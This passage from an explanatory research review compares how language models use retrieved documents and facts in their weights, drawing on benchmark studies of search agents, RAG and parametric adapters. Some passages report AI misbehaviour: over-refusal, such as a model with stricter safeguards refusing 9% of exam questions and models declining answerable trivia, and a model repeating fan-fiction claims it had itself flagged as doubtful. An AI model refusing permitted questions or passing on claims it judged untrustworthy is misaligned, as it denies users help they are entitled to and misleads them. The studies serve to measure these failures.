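Fine-tuning was much less accurate than retrieval, even with ten paraphrases in the training text. Its accuracy rose with every paraphrase added, which fits the evidence that models learn facts better from varied wording. Combining fine-tuning with retrieval was less accurate than retrieval alone. Mistral, for example, scored 83.0% when it was fine-tuned on paraphrases and also given passages.

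The test favoured retrieval because GPT-4 had written each question from one passage, so a model that retrieved the passage usually only had to find the answer in it. Ovadia and colleagues also compared the methods on exam questions in subjects they chose for needing little reasoning, such as anatomy and astronomy. Retrieval generally scored higher there too, but by a much smaller margin.

Fine-tuning has since become more competitive with retrieval. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that training Llama 3 8B on text generated by EntiGraph raised its score from 39.5% to 56.2%, close to the score with retrieval, without access to the original articles and books.

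*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) reports that a model trained on generated text beat retrieval on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Four earlier methods of generating the text fell short, even with up to 700 million tokens and a 70-billion-parameter model generating them. Results from two new techniques kept improving with more text and a stronger model generating it, until the trained model overtook retrieval. Training can therefore overcome retrieval's advantage for new facts, but it requires generating an enormous amount of text about a small library.

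Comparisons of this kind can also overstate the benefit of fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) points out that training on questions and answers teaches a model the format of the test as well as the facts, so a higher score may reflect either.

### Exam questions that need reasoning

Some researchers treat the common observation as settled. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026), which proposes a training method, states as background that when facts stay outside a language model's weights, the model "cannot reason over them natively." It cites earlier papers for this claim but doesn't test it. If the claim were true in general, retrieval should do little to improve models' scores on exams that require reasoning.

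Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, found that retrieval often improves benchmark results a lot. They suspected that earlier studies had seen no benefit because they searched an unsuitable collection of text, usually Wikipedia. They built a larger collection called CompactDS, which contains 380 billion words of filtered web pages, mathematics, academic papers, textbooks, books and forum posts. For each question, a single search retrieved the ten best passages of 256 words each, and the model answered with these in its context.

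The tests included MMLU Pro, which covers 14 academic subjects; AGI Eval, taken from exams such as the SAT and the LSAT; MATH, a set of competition problems; and GPQA, graduate-level science questions designed so that a web search is of little help to non-experts. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first without retrieval and then with it:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
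| MMLU Pro | 39.8 → 53.1 | 49.4 → 60.6 | 57.8 → 65.4 |
| AGI Eval | 56.2 → 58.9 | 65.1 → 67.3 | 71.1 → 72.2 |
| MATH | 46.9 → 55.9 | 56.3 → 60.3 | 72.3 → 77.0 |
| GPQA physics | 26.7 → 29.4 | 38.5 → 42.2 | 64.2 → 62.0 |
| GPQA biology | 47.4 → 47.4 | 56.4 → 52.6 | 78.2 → 73.1 |
| GPQA chemistry | 25.7 → 29.0 | 29.5 → 27.3 | 50.8 → 45.4 |

The gains on MATH are the most relevant here. Each competition problem has its own numbers, so the model usually can't copy the answer from a passage about a similar problem and has to apply a method or a theorem from it instead. Ruis and colleagues traced such methods to documents in the training data, but here the model got them from its context.

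The choice of texts to search made a large difference. Searching only mathematical texts raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on MATH to 52.7%. With the Wikipedia collection most common in this research, it scored 46.1%, slightly below its score with no retrieval. Averaged over all the tests, that collection added less than one point. Researchers who searched only Wikipedia could easily have concluded that retrieval doesn't help reasoning.

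Some of the gain may come from leaked test questions, because these exams are widely available on the web. Lyu and colleagues deleted paragraphs that closely matched a test question, but such a filter can miss reworded copies. When they used Google Search as the library, filtering out matching text lowered Llama's score on MMLU Pro from 46.4% to 42.8%, so leaked questions can raise scores considerably.

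The 70-billion-weight model's losses on GPQA are an exception. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this model was already much better at step-by-step reasoning, so retrieval had less to add. That would explain a small gain but not a loss. Distractors may have interrupted reasoning that would otherwise have worked, as may have happened in the DeR² benchmark. GPQA has only 448 questions in total, so chance could also explain part of the loss in any one subject.

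Some strong models scored lower with retrieval, but QwQ 32B, which writes long reasoning traces, improved from 58.1% to 63.1% on a selection of 198 GPQA questions and from 91.0% to 93.2% on 500 MATH problems. The GPQA gain is about ten questions.

Lyu and colleagues also estimated how much a better choice of passages could improve the results. From 100 candidates for each question, they picked the three that most increased the probability of the right answer. The average score of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, MMLU Pro and AGI Eval rose from 55.0% to 71.2%, slightly above the 70-billion-weight model without retrieval. This method is impractical because it requires knowing the answer, and it favours passages that give the answer away. But the result suggests that the small model could use much more of the library than an ordinary search found.

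Results from smaller studies are mixed. *How to Discover Knowledge for FutureG* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about technical standards for mobile networks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning generally didn't help when the models had no documents, and in many cases lowered accuracy by up to 7%. With retrieved documents, it consistently helped Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 7B. For these two models, reasoning was more useful with retrieved facts than with learned ones, contrary to the common observation.

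By contrast, *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that retrieved background knowledge made three models worse at writing code to solve problems about networks of connected points. Their scores fell by 4.7% to 7.8% of their original values. A model may gain little from reading about an algorithm that it already knows how to program.

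### When the search itself needs reasoning

A model can't reason with a document that the search doesn't find, and finding it sometimes takes reasoning too. Someone may ask when the Hallsey vet must leave for her appointment without mentioning ferries. A search engine that looks for similar wording will then return pages about vets instead of the council's ferry notice.

*BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,384 such queries. Many come from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For these, the relevant documents are web pages that a well-received answer cited and that three annotators all judged useful. The pages usually explain a concept the answer depends on without stating the answer. Other queries are coding or mathematics problems, where the relevant document may be a solved problem that uses the same theorem.

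Search systems did badly on BRIGHT. The benchmark uses nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. One leading system scored 18.3, compared with 59.0 on a standard benchmark. Scores improved considerably when a language model first reasoned about the query and the system searched with that reasoning instead of the original question. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) reports that queries expanded this way by GPT-4 raised the average score on BRIGHT from 18.6 to 24.7. Even ReasonIR, a system trained for such searches, improved from 24.1 to 30.2.

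Su and colleagues also tested whether the documents led to better answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the Stack Exchange questions and graded its own answers. Its average score was 77.7 with no documents and 1.9 points higher with documents from the best search system. When the researchers supplied the relevant documents directly, it scored 81.8. The benefit of these documents varied by field, from 1.8 points in robotics to 7.9 in psychology.

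The modest gain of 4.1 points from ideal documents could mean that Claude used them poorly, or that it already knew most of the concepts, since Stack Exchange and the pages it links to are common in training data. The experiment can't separate these explanations. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes a later version of the benchmark, BRIGHT-Pro, which also draws on Stack Exchange, so using it to test answers would have the same problem.

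Two studies from 2026 found that retrieval played a larger role in multi-hop questions. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* introduced a benchmark of recent, specialist questions that models could not answer well from their weights. Retrieval produced large and consistent gains, but one crude method scored lower than the model alone. It filled the prompt with every fact directly linked to the subject in a database, relevant or not.

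*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compared two ways of supplying documents for 50 questions that each needed facts from several places. In one, three models received every article with a needed fact, mixed with 20 distractors. In the other, they received the top passages from a search of 609 articles. All three models answered more questions correctly with the full set of articles than with the search results, even when the search returned 100 passages. The top four passages contained all the needed facts for only 14% of the questions. When a system fails on such a question, the search may not have given the model all the facts it needed.

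### Whether small models can use what they retrieve

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) came to the opposite conclusion about models with up to 7 billion weights. Pandey sorted questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA by whether each model answered them correctly without documents. Each model then answered them again, once with ordinary search results and once with a passage certain to contain the answer.

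| Model | Missed questions, search results | Missed questions, passage with answer | Known questions, search results | Known questions, passage with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.6% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.2% | 12.8% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.0% | 14.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

Even when the text it was given contained the answer, the largest of these models correctly answered only about one in seven of the questions it had missed without the text, and it missed more than four in ten of those it had answered correctly. Pandey concludes that the main obstacle for small models is using the text, not finding it.

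The passages have a serious problem, however, because a passage qualified if it contained the words of the answer, whether or not it was about the question. For a question about Dante's birthplace, any passage that mentioned Florence qualified. The library held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet it had a qualifying passage for 76% of the questions. The best search found the answer among its top 20 passages only 23% of the time. Many of the qualifying passages probably mentioned the answer by coincidence. Pandey found that removing the lowest-scoring 15% of passages made almost no difference, but that may not have removed enough of the coincidental matches.

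If so, many of the apparent failures were reasonable. The 7-billion-parameter model declined to answer in 24% of its failures, which is the right response when a passage doesn't support any answer. The scoring was also strict. Counting answers that were correct but too long, or that partly matched, would raise the 14.6% to about 21%.

The losses on known questions are also somewhat inflated, because the study selected questions the model had just answered correctly, including by luck. A model that gets a question right by luck will often get it wrong the next time, whatever is in the prompt. Overall, a passage with the answer raised the 7-billion-weight model's score by 4.2 percentage points.

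Other tests show that small models can use a retrieved passage when it answers the question. In *Agri-Query* (2025), models answered questions about an agricultural machine from its manual, and had to recognise when the manual contained no answer. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 86.1%, close to the 88.0% of Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Pocket RAG* (2026) tested even smaller models on multiple-choice questions about first aid. Retrieval raised Llama 3 1B from 31% to 62.5%, and Qwen3 0.6B reached 94.5% with the best search set-up.

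These tests mostly require a model to find a stated fact, so they answer the question in Pandey's title but do not show that small models can reason with what they find. The gains on MATH in the CompactDS experiments are better evidence of such reasoning, although those models had 7 billion weights or more.

### Instructions to answer only from the context

The wording of the prompt can hide what a model knows. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) examines the effects of tampering with retrieved passages, but its tests with untampered passages are more useful here. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 37 different questions, mostly about famous subjects such as the Eiffel Tower. The prompt told it to answer only from the supplied context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information".

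| Text supplied | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% |
| Passages from a normal search | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| True passages on other topics | 0% | 100% |

Each row covers 147 runs because the questions were repeated. The model scored about six points lower with normal search results than with none. For example, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team when given no passages, but replied that it did not have enough information when the search results left this out. With passages on other topics, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, even though it could answer most of the questions from its weights.

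The row without passages used a different instruction, because a model can't answer only from a context it doesn't have. The change of instruction makes the six-point difference hard to interpret, especially with so few questions. The 147 refusals are much easier to interpret, because the model was following its instructions, as a developer who wanted to prevent guessing would want.

This is trained deference, and the same instruction could easily lead a model to summarize when the user wanted an inference. Suppose a travel company instructs a model to answer only from the documents supplied, and a search returns the Hallsey notice. A customer asks when to leave the island for an appointment early on Monday. To answer "Saturday", the model has to add information that isn't in the notice, such as how long the journey takes after the crossing. The answer that most clearly follows the instruction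 is that ferries do not run on Sundays and that the document gives no further information. A user who sees only this reply might conclude that the model can't reason with what it retrieves.

Fasolino did not test this case directly, since the questions asked for facts and the model either gave them or declined. Fasolino also did not give the model irrelevant passages along with permission to use its own knowledge. Pandey tried something similar with Qwen2.5 3B on 200 questions. The model scored 12.0% when told to answer from the search results, 12.5% when told to use them only if they helped, and 19.5% with no search results. Permission to ignore the results made almost no difference, so the instruction to use them can't have been the main reason this model did worse with them.

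## How deployed search agents use what they find

In ordinary RAG, a program runs one search and the model answers from the results. A *search agent* decides when to search and what to search for. It reasons about the question, issues a query, reads the results and repeats these steps until it is ready to answer. OpenAI's and Google's Deep Research products work this way.

An agent has more opportunities than a RAG system to reason with retrieved facts, because each thing it reads can suggest the next query. It can also rely more on its weights, by searching for something it already suspects. Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *LiveBrowseComp* that agents often guess an answer from memory and use the web to check it.

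### Answers the agents already knew

Fan and colleagues first tested six models without tools on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions meant to require long browsing. A typical question gives obscure clues about a college, such as a three-day event it held in 2002, and asks for its name. Each model had four attempts at each question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions from its weights alone. This count is generous, since a model with a 14% chance on every attempt would reach about the same figure, but few people could name the college even with four guesses.

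The next test used BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs BrowseComp questions with a fixed library of documents. Fan and colleagues removed every document that supported a correct answer and left only irrelevant or misleadingly similar ones. The agents could search as usual but never find the evidence. On average they solved 6.2% of the questions, compared with 26.1% when they had no tools. MiniMax's score fell from 44.5% without tools to 8.0% with search.

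Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. But when the search found nothing, these agents usually didn't keep a correct guess, as they would have if they relied on memory. They behaved more like the instruction-tuned Gemma model that declined to answer easy trivia questions after reading an unrelated document.

The prompts probably contributed to the fall. The prompt used without tools instructed the models to "make your best educated guess". The default prompt for the search agents instructed them to cross-check credible sources and avoid unsupported speculation, so an agent following it had good reason to drop an answer it could not support.

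### Evidence that agents find but don't use

Fan and colleagues also traced where the key information in each agent's queries first appeared when the agents worked on BrowseComp-Plus with a complete library. For every model, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. The share passed 60% later in the search, and The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* gives 70% to 80%, based on the paper's chart.

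This count may overstate how much the agents relied on their weights, because it doesn't separate recall from inference. Suppose an agent reads on one page that the Hallsey vet lives on an island and on another that the vet operates on the mainland, and then searches for a ferry timetable. If neither page mentioned ferries, the query would count as the model's own, even though the agent inferred it from two retrieved facts.

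Starting from a guess can also be a sensible way to search, as long as the agent drops the guess when the evidence favors another answer. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) warns that a wrong first candidate can easily misdirect the rest of an agent's search.

Fan and colleagues also checked what happened after a search returned a document that supported the answer. The evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds 24.7% of the time for GLM-5.1, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5 and 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2.

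At least two-thirds of the time, these agents did not immediately summarise the evidence or reason with it. Yu and colleagues found that models made worse use of documents that arrived after a long stretch of reasoning, which may be part of the cause.

The agents may have used more of the evidence than these rates suggest. An agent that runs several similar queries may retrieve the same document each time, but it doesn't need to mention the document every time. Evidence that an agent picked up in the fourth round would also count as unused. Because the questions were older, the agents had sometimes already learned the answer and needed the document less.

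### Questions about the last 90 days

Fan and colleagues built a new benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, to remove the effect of memory from the comparison. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. The facts come from databases of news, films, games, sports, earthquakes and software flaws, and the researchers excluded events that had received wide coverage.

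One question starts from a software flaw disclosed in 2026. It asks for the year of an older flaw of the same type, in an email marketing tool, whose severity score was 0.7 points higher. To check every clue, an agent has to find the new flaw, read its score, add 0.7 and compare the result with the older flaw's score, so summarising the page about the new flaw would not answer the question.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. These are the scores with tools for eight of the 11 models, averaged over four attempts:

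| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the drop in scores as 25 to 40 points, but the full results show drops of 14 to 36. The models' ranking also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 scored lowest on BrowseComp but beat five other models on the new questions.

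The new questions do not seem inherently harder. Human annotators, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. So the agents had probably relied heavily on facts stored in their weights to answer BrowseComp questions. The agents also took longer on the new questions. They had answered many BrowseComp questions after very few searches, but they answered few of the new ones that quickly.

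The same results are good evidence that agents can reason with what they find. Eight of the 11 agents scored above the annotators' 31% on questions where the agents' memory was almost useless. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because the researchers had removed any new question that a person could solve within 30 minutes. Even so, a model that could only repeat what it read would struggle with questions that require several connected searches.

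Some of the summarising that users notice may happen before the model sees the text. The page-reading tool in these tests condensed each page according to the agent's stated goal. If an agent opens a page about Hallsey to find the vet's address, the tool may leave out the note about Sunday ferries, and the agent then can't reason with it.

Fan and colleagues didn't measure how the agents used evidence on the new questions, where they had few guesses of their own to confirm. Measuring this would be the most useful follow-up. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), which has 400 English and 400 Chinese questions about recent facts, would also be suitable for this test. Three AI agents generate and check its questions, so new ones can easily replace the old once models have learned the answers.

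### When more searching makes the answer worse

Agents also search when searching won't help. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues at Apple (2026) studied this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* with 1,188 questions, half of which have no proper answer. Some of these are about the future, and some contain a false premise, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Others leave out a necessary detail, such as whether "What is the capital of Georgia?" refers to the country or the American state. The right response to such questions is to abstain, which here includes saying that nobody knows or asking what the user meant.

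Nine models answered questions first without searching and then with up to ten searches of Wikipedia. Searching raised their average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable questions, the rate at which they correctly abstained fell from about 54% to 48%. The small model Hermes3-3B accounts for more than half of that fall, since its rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models' rates fell by an average of about 2.5 points, although Kimi-K2's improved slightly.

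OpenAI's o4-mini became much more accurate on answerable questions after its first search. The benefit levelled off after about seven searches, while abstention kept getting worse. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the computation used per correct response but didn't improve overall accuracy, which went from 60.4% to 60.0%.

How often the models abstained depended heavily on what their searches returned. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that suggested there wasn't one. On unanswerable questions, six models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time when all the sorted documents seemed to support an answer, compared with 89% to 99% when all of them suggested there was no answer.

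Here the models seem to have followed the retrieved text closely. Some of the difference must come from the questions, because documents are more likely to point out a mistake in a question when it is obvious, and a model could also notice an obvious mistake unaided. For each question, the researchers added ten documents to the library saying that the question had no answer. This raised abstention only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the searches seldom returned the new documents.

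Web pages mostly record what people know, so an agent looking for proof that a question has no answer will often find none and keep searching. Telling the models that they could abstain raised the rate more than the extra documents did, to 60.2%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

### Conflicting and unhelpful results

Answerable questions can also have misleading search results. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SealQA*, wrote 254 questions for which a Google search returns conflicting pages or pages without the answer. They call this set Seal-Hard. These are some of the scores:

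| Model | How it got search results | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | A program put Google results in the prompt | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Its own searches | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | Its own searches | 16.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | Its own searches | 37.8% | 63.8% |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell most on facts that never change, from 32.9% to 15.2%, and rose slightly on facts that change within a year. One would expect this if the search results displaced correct answers already in the model's weights.

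The newer GPT-5 models did not show this weakness, but they also chose their own queries. That seems to help, since GPT-4.1's score rose by 5.5 points when it ran its own searches and fell by 0.4 when a program supplied Google results. Pham and colleagues also tested the GPT-5 models after publishing the questions, so the models may have found some of the answers online.

To separate searching from reasoning, the researchers gave some models only the documents that contained or implied the answer. GPT-4.1 then scored 48.0%, more than twice its score with search, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.2%. Finding the right documents was therefore a large part of the problem. But both models still failed about half the time without any irrelevant documents to distract them, which is direct evidence that they have trouble reasoning with retrieved facts.

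The questions are unusually hard because the writers revised each one until several models repeatedly failed it. Five NLP researchers averaged only 50.4% on a sample of the questions when given one page with the right answer and four misleading pages.

SealQA also tested whether models overlook a document in the middle of a long prompt, as earlier models tended to. GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Scout showed no consistent drop in accuracy when the right document was in the middle. Irrelevant, misleading documents still lowered accuracy, though much less in the newer models. When the right document came first, raising their number from 12 to 30 cut GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 24.0% to 3.9%, but GPT-4.1 mini's only from 32.7% to 29.5%.

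### Sources that models distrust but still repeat

When pages conflict, an agent has to decide which to believe. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) found that models could say which sources were more trustworthy but often failed to act on that judgment. The test used generated documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters, written in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. Each document had a matching web address, and the prompts told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

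The table shows how often four models failed when the unreliable source was fan fiction. The last three are reasoning models:

| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "I don't know" when only the fan fiction has an answer | 99.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Choose *Britannica*'s figure over the one in the fan fiction | 24.3% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Write a summary that leaves out the fan fiction's claims | 29.5% | 33.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

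Reasoning models clearly do better when two sources contradict each other. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that they do better on all three tasks, but o3 did worse than GPT-4o on the summaries. When sources contradict each other, a model has to compare them, and a reasoning model can do so in its reasoning trace. Summarizing doesn't require that comparison, since each source contributes a different fact.

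A model can flag a source as doubtful and still repeat its claims, as one of Gemini's traces shows. Gemini wrote early on that fan fiction is creative writing and that it should use the document with caution. It then drafted a sentence about grants for local projects, which only the fan fiction had mentioned, and named the invented grant programme in its final summary.

This is one of the clearest examples of the common gap between judging a source and acting on that judgement. Gemini had learned in training that fan fiction is not evidence, and had even written this down, yet it passed the claim on. The models tested all date from mid-2025 or earlier. Current ones may well do better, since the gap was already small for reasoning models when sources conflicted.

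### Scores with and without tools

Developers often publish a model's scores on the same hard questions with and without tools, and comparing the two seems a simple way to measure how well the model uses what it finds. Many use Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's tests. Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, scored 59.0% and 64.5%, according to a reader's list in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion. Anthropic has since upgraded the model twice, most recently in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

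Tools raised Mythos Preview's score by 7.9 points, equivalent to about 200 questions, or 18% of those it missed without tools. The tools included code execution as well as web search, and the model could work through up to three million tokens, so not all of the gain came from retrieved facts. Like most benchmark scores, these don't show whether the model copied an answer or worked it out.

How much searching can help depends on the questions, so a small gain doesn't mean that a model uses documents poorly. Fan and colleagues found that tools raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 49.4 points on BrowseComp, which asks for obscure facts. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools raised the scores of MiniMax M2.5, Seed 2.0 and Kimi K2.6 by only 5.8 to 9.0 points. Many of the exam's questions may require a difficult derivation that nobody has published.

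Leaked answers can inflate a model's score when it uses tools. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts, marking an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had looked it up on such a site. Refusals can lower scores. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, which has stricter safeguards than Mythos 5, refused 9% of the questions and scored 53%.

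A score with tools is even harder to interpret on its own. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, both with tools. Astra may have scored lower because it knew less to begin with or because it gained less from searching.

To measure how well models reason with retrieved facts, developers could add a third score by testing the model with the necessary documents already in the prompt. If it scored higher than it did with tools, that would suggest that it had failed to find those documents or had overlooked them among others. Any questions it still missed would be more likely to reflect failures of reasoning.

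## Methods meant to make models reason more with new facts

If models reason better with facts in their weights, as is commonly observed, a system should do better when it converts retrieved documents into weights instead of reading them. In *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Su, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this by building such a system, Parametric RAG. They argue that text in the context affects only the attention computations a model makes while answering, so the model may never use it as effectively as what it has learned. Other methods leave the facts in the context and change either how much the model processes them beforehand or when it receives them.

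### Turning documents into weights

Parametric RAG prepares each document in advance:

1. A language model rewrites the document once and writes three questions about it, with answers.
2. The program trains an adapter on these texts.
3. When a user asks a question, an ordinary search picks three documents. The program adds their adapters to the weights, and the model answers without seeing the documents.

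The adapters are of a common kind called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a table of weights W, LoRA trains two much thinner tables, A and B, and the model uses

W′ = W + ABᵀ

In Llama 3 8B, each such W has 4,096 × 14,336 entries, or about 59 million. A and B have two columns each, so together they have 2 × (4,096 + 14,336) entries, or about 37,000. The adapter for one document takes up 4.7 megabytes across all the layers.

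In the first results, storing facts in the weights seemed to work better than putting documents in the prompt. Llama 3 8B's F1 score on HotpotQA's multi-hop questions was 22.8 with the documents in the prompt, 35.6 with the adapters and 45.6 with both. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the scores were 33.7, 39.3 and 42.6, in the same order. The pattern did not always hold for a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 26.7 on HotpotQA with the documents and 20.0 with the adapters.

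Part of this advantage came from the scoring. F1 penalises extra words, and Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that models with adapters tend to give shorter answers. One question was what the singer Tamar Braxton had fractured in an accident. A model with the article in its prompt answered "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth" and scored 0.33 out of 1. The same model with the adapter answered "her nose" and scored 1. When Tang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer was correct, and removed worked examples from the prompts and the training data, models with adapters no longer did consistently better than models with the text in their prompts.

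They also supplied the right passages directly, so that search errors could not affect the comparison. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B. The news articles date from 2025, after the model's training data ended:

| Questions | No passages | Passages in the prompt | Passages in the weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, single facts | 13.7% | 74.0% | 21.7% | 80.0% |
| News, several facts | 18.0% | 65.7% | 19.0% | 74.3% |
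| 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.0% | 57.0% | 30.7% | 64.0% |
| HotpotQA | 20.3% | 67.3% | 32.3% | 80.7% |

On news questions that required several facts, the passages raised accuracy by about 48 points when they were placed in the prompt and by one point when they were put into the weights. This is strong evidence that moving a fact into the weights is not enough to make it easier to reason with. It is weaker evidence about ingrained facts, because one rewrite and three questions are very little training text compared with what EntiGraph generates.

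The benefit in the last column is harder to explain, because the passages are already in the prompt and the weights hold only a poor copy of them. Tang and colleagues think the adapters hold a general sense of the document that guides the model's reading. To test this, they gave the model that read the passages a single general adapter, trained on 400 examples from the same kind of data. This usually helped less than the document's own adapters, but in one of six comparisons it helped more, and in another almost as much. Some of the benefit must therefore come from practice at answering questions.

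### Adapters that mostly teach reading

A later experiment separated that practice from knowledge of the document by swapping adapters. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on each of 150 Wikipedia articles. They then asked the model about an article using either that article's adapter or one trained on a different article. In one test the model had the article in its prompt, and in the other it had to fill in a blank in a sentence from memory.

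They measured how much of the benefit a wrong adapter could supply:

share = (score with wrong adapter − score with none) / (score with own adapter − score with none)

The share was 82% with the article in the prompt and 2%, indistinguishable from zero, without it. So the adapters stored some facts, but when the text was present, most of their benefit came from a skill that worked on any text.

When the article was in the prompt, an adapter trained only on the questions and answers raised the model's F1 score from 0.50 to 0.77, close to the 0.82 of an adapter also trained on the article. But the first adapter made the model worse at recalling the article's facts than it was with no adapter.

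A model can evidently get much better at using a retrieved document without learning anything about it. This favours explanations based on training over those based on where the fact is. But the skill may be fairly shallow. Most of the questions were about stated facts, and part of what carries over may be the habit of giving short, exact answers.

When Pulici and colleagues merged separate adapters for 16 or more articles, the merged adapter kept 87% to 89% of the benefit when the text was in the prompt, but only 12% to 16% when it wasn't. One adapter trained on all the articles together kept 94% of the benefit without the text. Two-hop questions often need facts from separate documents, so a merging method that loses facts is poorly suited to them.

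Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, suspect that every document's adapter contains its own copy of the question-answering skill, and that these copies interfere when merged. Their version works in three steps:

1. The program trains one task adapter on general examples, without any passages in the prompts, and then freezes it.
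2. It trains an adapter for each document with the task adapter in place. A penalty discourages the document adapter from responding to the same directions in the model's hidden state.
3. At answering time, it adds the task adapter once, plus a weighted average of the document adapters.

Accuracy was often steadier than with the original method as the number of documents rose from one to ten. But ordinary RAG remained competitive on some tests, and the paper calls the results preliminary. Separating the skill seems to make merging safer, but that doesn't mean the model reasons better than it would with the text.

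A system that stores facts in several adapters must also select the right one for each question. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) reports that the model could recall facts from adapters trained on parts of a database of linked facts, but that the question alone was not enough to select the right adapter.

The adapters also take considerable computation, storage and loading time. Su, Yan and colleagues estimate that preparing them saves computation overall once a service answers more than twice as many questions as it has documents. Tang and colleagues calculate that adapters for 900 documents would need nearly six gigabytes of storage, even for a model with 1.5 billion weights. They add that current systems load and switch adapters so slowly that, when many people use the method at once, it takes longer than having the model read the text.

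### Models that write their own training text

Parametric RAG trains on whatever questions a model writes. SEAL, introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), also trains the model to write more useful text. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. SEAL fine-tunes the model on this text, tests it without the passage, and uses reinforcement learning to favour self-edits that lead to better answers.

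After this training, Qwen2.5 7B answered 47.0% of questions correctly when it had learned one passage, and 43.8% when it had learned 200 together. Both scores were higher than those from training on the passages alone, and the first was also higher than the score from training on text written by the much larger GPT-4.1. The self-edits became more detailed as training continued. Prompting the model for longer self-edits produced a similar gain, so some of the improvement may come from their length.

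SEAL supports the idea that facts become more usable when the training text states what follows from them, but its test mainly measures recall. The questions come from SQuAD, a benchmark whose answers are phrases in the passage, so a model with the passage in its prompt would only need to find them. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) lets the model design its own templates for self-edits but uses the same kind of test.

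### Training something that stays in the context

These methods move the fact into the weights and also give it extra training. Cartridges give it extra training but leave the model's weights unchanged. While a model reads a text, it stores intermediate results for every token, and attention draws on these when it answers. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) trains a much smaller set of such results to stand in for the whole text. The model reads this cartridge through attention, as it would read the text.

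They call the training method self-study:

1. The program cuts the text into chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
2. With one chunk in its context, the model asks itself a question or sets itself a task, and responds. Five kinds of generic instruction keep these conversations varied.
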